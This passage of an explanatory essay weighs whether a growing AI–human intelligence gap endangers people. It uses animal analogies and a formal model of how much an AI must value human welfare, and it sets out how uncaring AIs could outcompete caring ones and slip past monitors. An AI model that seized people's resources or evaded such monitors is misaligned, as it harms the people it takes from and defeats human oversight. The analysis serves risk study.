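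As an AI becomes more capable, the damage people can do also becomes a smaller share of its output. Suppose an AI that no longer needs people produces 100 units and people could destroy 30. The threat of a 30 percent loss is enough to protect their 20 percent share. If the AI later produces 1,000 units and people can still destroy only 30, the loss would be 3 percent, which is too small to protect them. In this model, people are safe partly because they can harm the AI, so losing that ability makes them worse off.

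Mohseni accepts that people might be as well off as before if an AI could get everything it wanted without taking anything from them. This is the strongest argument that a wider gap is safer, but it depends on what the AI wants rather than how far ahead of people it is.

### What animals can show

People often compare superintelligent AI to humans and its human neighbors to animals. Some of the most common comparisons are these:

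| Animal | Threat to people | What has mostly decided how it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Mosquitoes | High | People kill them where they can, but wiping them out is hard |
| Ants | Low | They breed fast and need little space, though builders destroy many nests |
| Honeybees | Low | People keep them because they make honey and pollinate crops |
| Horses | Low | People kept them for work, until machines replaced them |
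| Gorillas | Low | People destroyed much of their habitat and hunted them, then protected some of them |

Gans uses mosquitoes as evidence that people know the costs of wiping out a lesser species. But many people would gladly wipe out the mosquito species that spread malaria. Those species survive largely because they are hard to wipe out, so their survival is little evidence of what happens to a weak species that is easy to remove.

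The way people treat ants comes closest to the hope that a superior mind would ignore inferior ones. A builder doesn't fear or hate ants, and usually doesn't look for them before digging. Most ants are fine because they are numerous and can live almost anywhere. People would be more vulnerable because, like gorillas, they are large, breed slowly and need a lot of land.

Intelligence doesn't explain well how animals fare around humans. Sailors and the animals they brought with them wiped out the dodo, a flightless bird that was neither clever nor dangerous. Gorillas fit the claim that near-equals fare worse, since they are much closer to humans in intelligence than ants are. But they are endangered because people wanted their forests, and their numbers have recovered in some places because people chose to protect them.

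An animal's usefulness to people can matter a great deal, but it can end suddenly. Mohseni notes that the United States lost most of its horses and mules once tractors and motor vehicles replaced them. People still rely on bees because nobody has found a cheap substitute for them.

Grace points out that elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but don't rule them, so greater intelligence doesn't automatically bring control. This is a fair objection to assuming that any smarter AI would take over. But elephants and gnats hardly compete for anything, so we can't learn much from the example about what happens when a more intelligent species wants what another one has.

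The number of species people leave alone is a poor measure of the danger from AI. Most of those species live in places people don't use, and the count leaves out species people have already destroyed. Animals also had no part in designing humans or choosing their goals, whereas people can do both for AI.

### An AI that cares about people

If an AI cared about people, that would add to *V* even if they weren't useful. A parent doesn't become more dangerous to a baby by being stronger or smarter. If the AI cared reliably, a wider gap could make people safer, because the AI would be better at protecting them.

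The amount of care needed depends on what else the AI wants. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't need people gives the weight α to human welfare and 1 − α to its own goal. It will leave people as well off as they were before AI only if

α*b* ≥ (1 − α)*kx*

Here *b* is human welfare before AI, which is about 0.63 in the model, *x* is the share of resources that people need, and *k* is how much the AI can produce with all the resources. The left side is what the AI gains from people's welfare, and the right side is what it gives up. If people need 20 percent of resources, α must be at least 24 percent when *k* is 1, 76 percent when *k* is 10, and 97 percent when *k* is 100. The exact figures depend on the units, but in any units, the more the AI can do with the resources, the more it must care about people to leave them their share.

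That conclusion assumes that the AI keeps valuing further gains and that people always need the same share. If AI made people's resources more productive as fast as it improved itself, the required weight would stop rising. And if people needed only the small share of sunlight in Yudkowsky's example, a weight of 0.07 percent would be enough even with *k* at one million. A small amount of care for people might therefore save them, but Yudkowsky argues that they can't count on AI having even that much unless someone builds it in.

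AIs that care about people would also have to survive competition with AIs that don't. If caring AIs leave 20 percent of resources to people and uncaring ones leave nothing, the uncaring ones have more to grow with. In Mohseni's model, the uncaring AIs spread unless their expected penalty is at least as large as the share that caring AIs give away. If monitors catch half of the uncaring AIs and take 30 percent of their resources, the expected penalty is 15 percent, which is below the 20 percent needed. If the monitors are AIs from the same population, catching offenders also gets harder as uncaring AIs spread.

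### What human decline would add

Because AI progress accounts for most of the gap, a decline in human intelligence would only slightly reduce the threat people pose to an AI. A person doesn't need a high IQ to cut off a data center's power, and people could use other AIs to plan an attack or build a rival AI. Less intelligent people would also need about as much food, land and energy, so the AI would have about as much to gain by taking those resources.

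A decline in human intelligence would do more to weaken people's protections than to strengthen them. Salib and Goldstein suggest keeping the peace between humans and AI partly by raising human abilities, through better defenses and new skills that complement AI's. People who lost skills would instead have less to offer in trade and might not notice when an AI offered them a bad deal.

The effects could also be uneven. In Mohseni's model, people gain leverage over an AI only if they supply something it can't get from anyone else. If 10,000 engineers can repair its chip factories, the AI can make them compete on price. If only 50 still know how, those 50 have a lot of leverage, but they may not use it to help other people.

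A decline in human ability would most seriously affect the work of building AI that cares about people, which requires experts who can tell whether an AI has the goals it appears to have. AI is improving so fast that a general decline over several generations might come too late to affect that work. But researchers who hand their own work to AI could lose the relevant skills within years, while people can still influence AI's goals.
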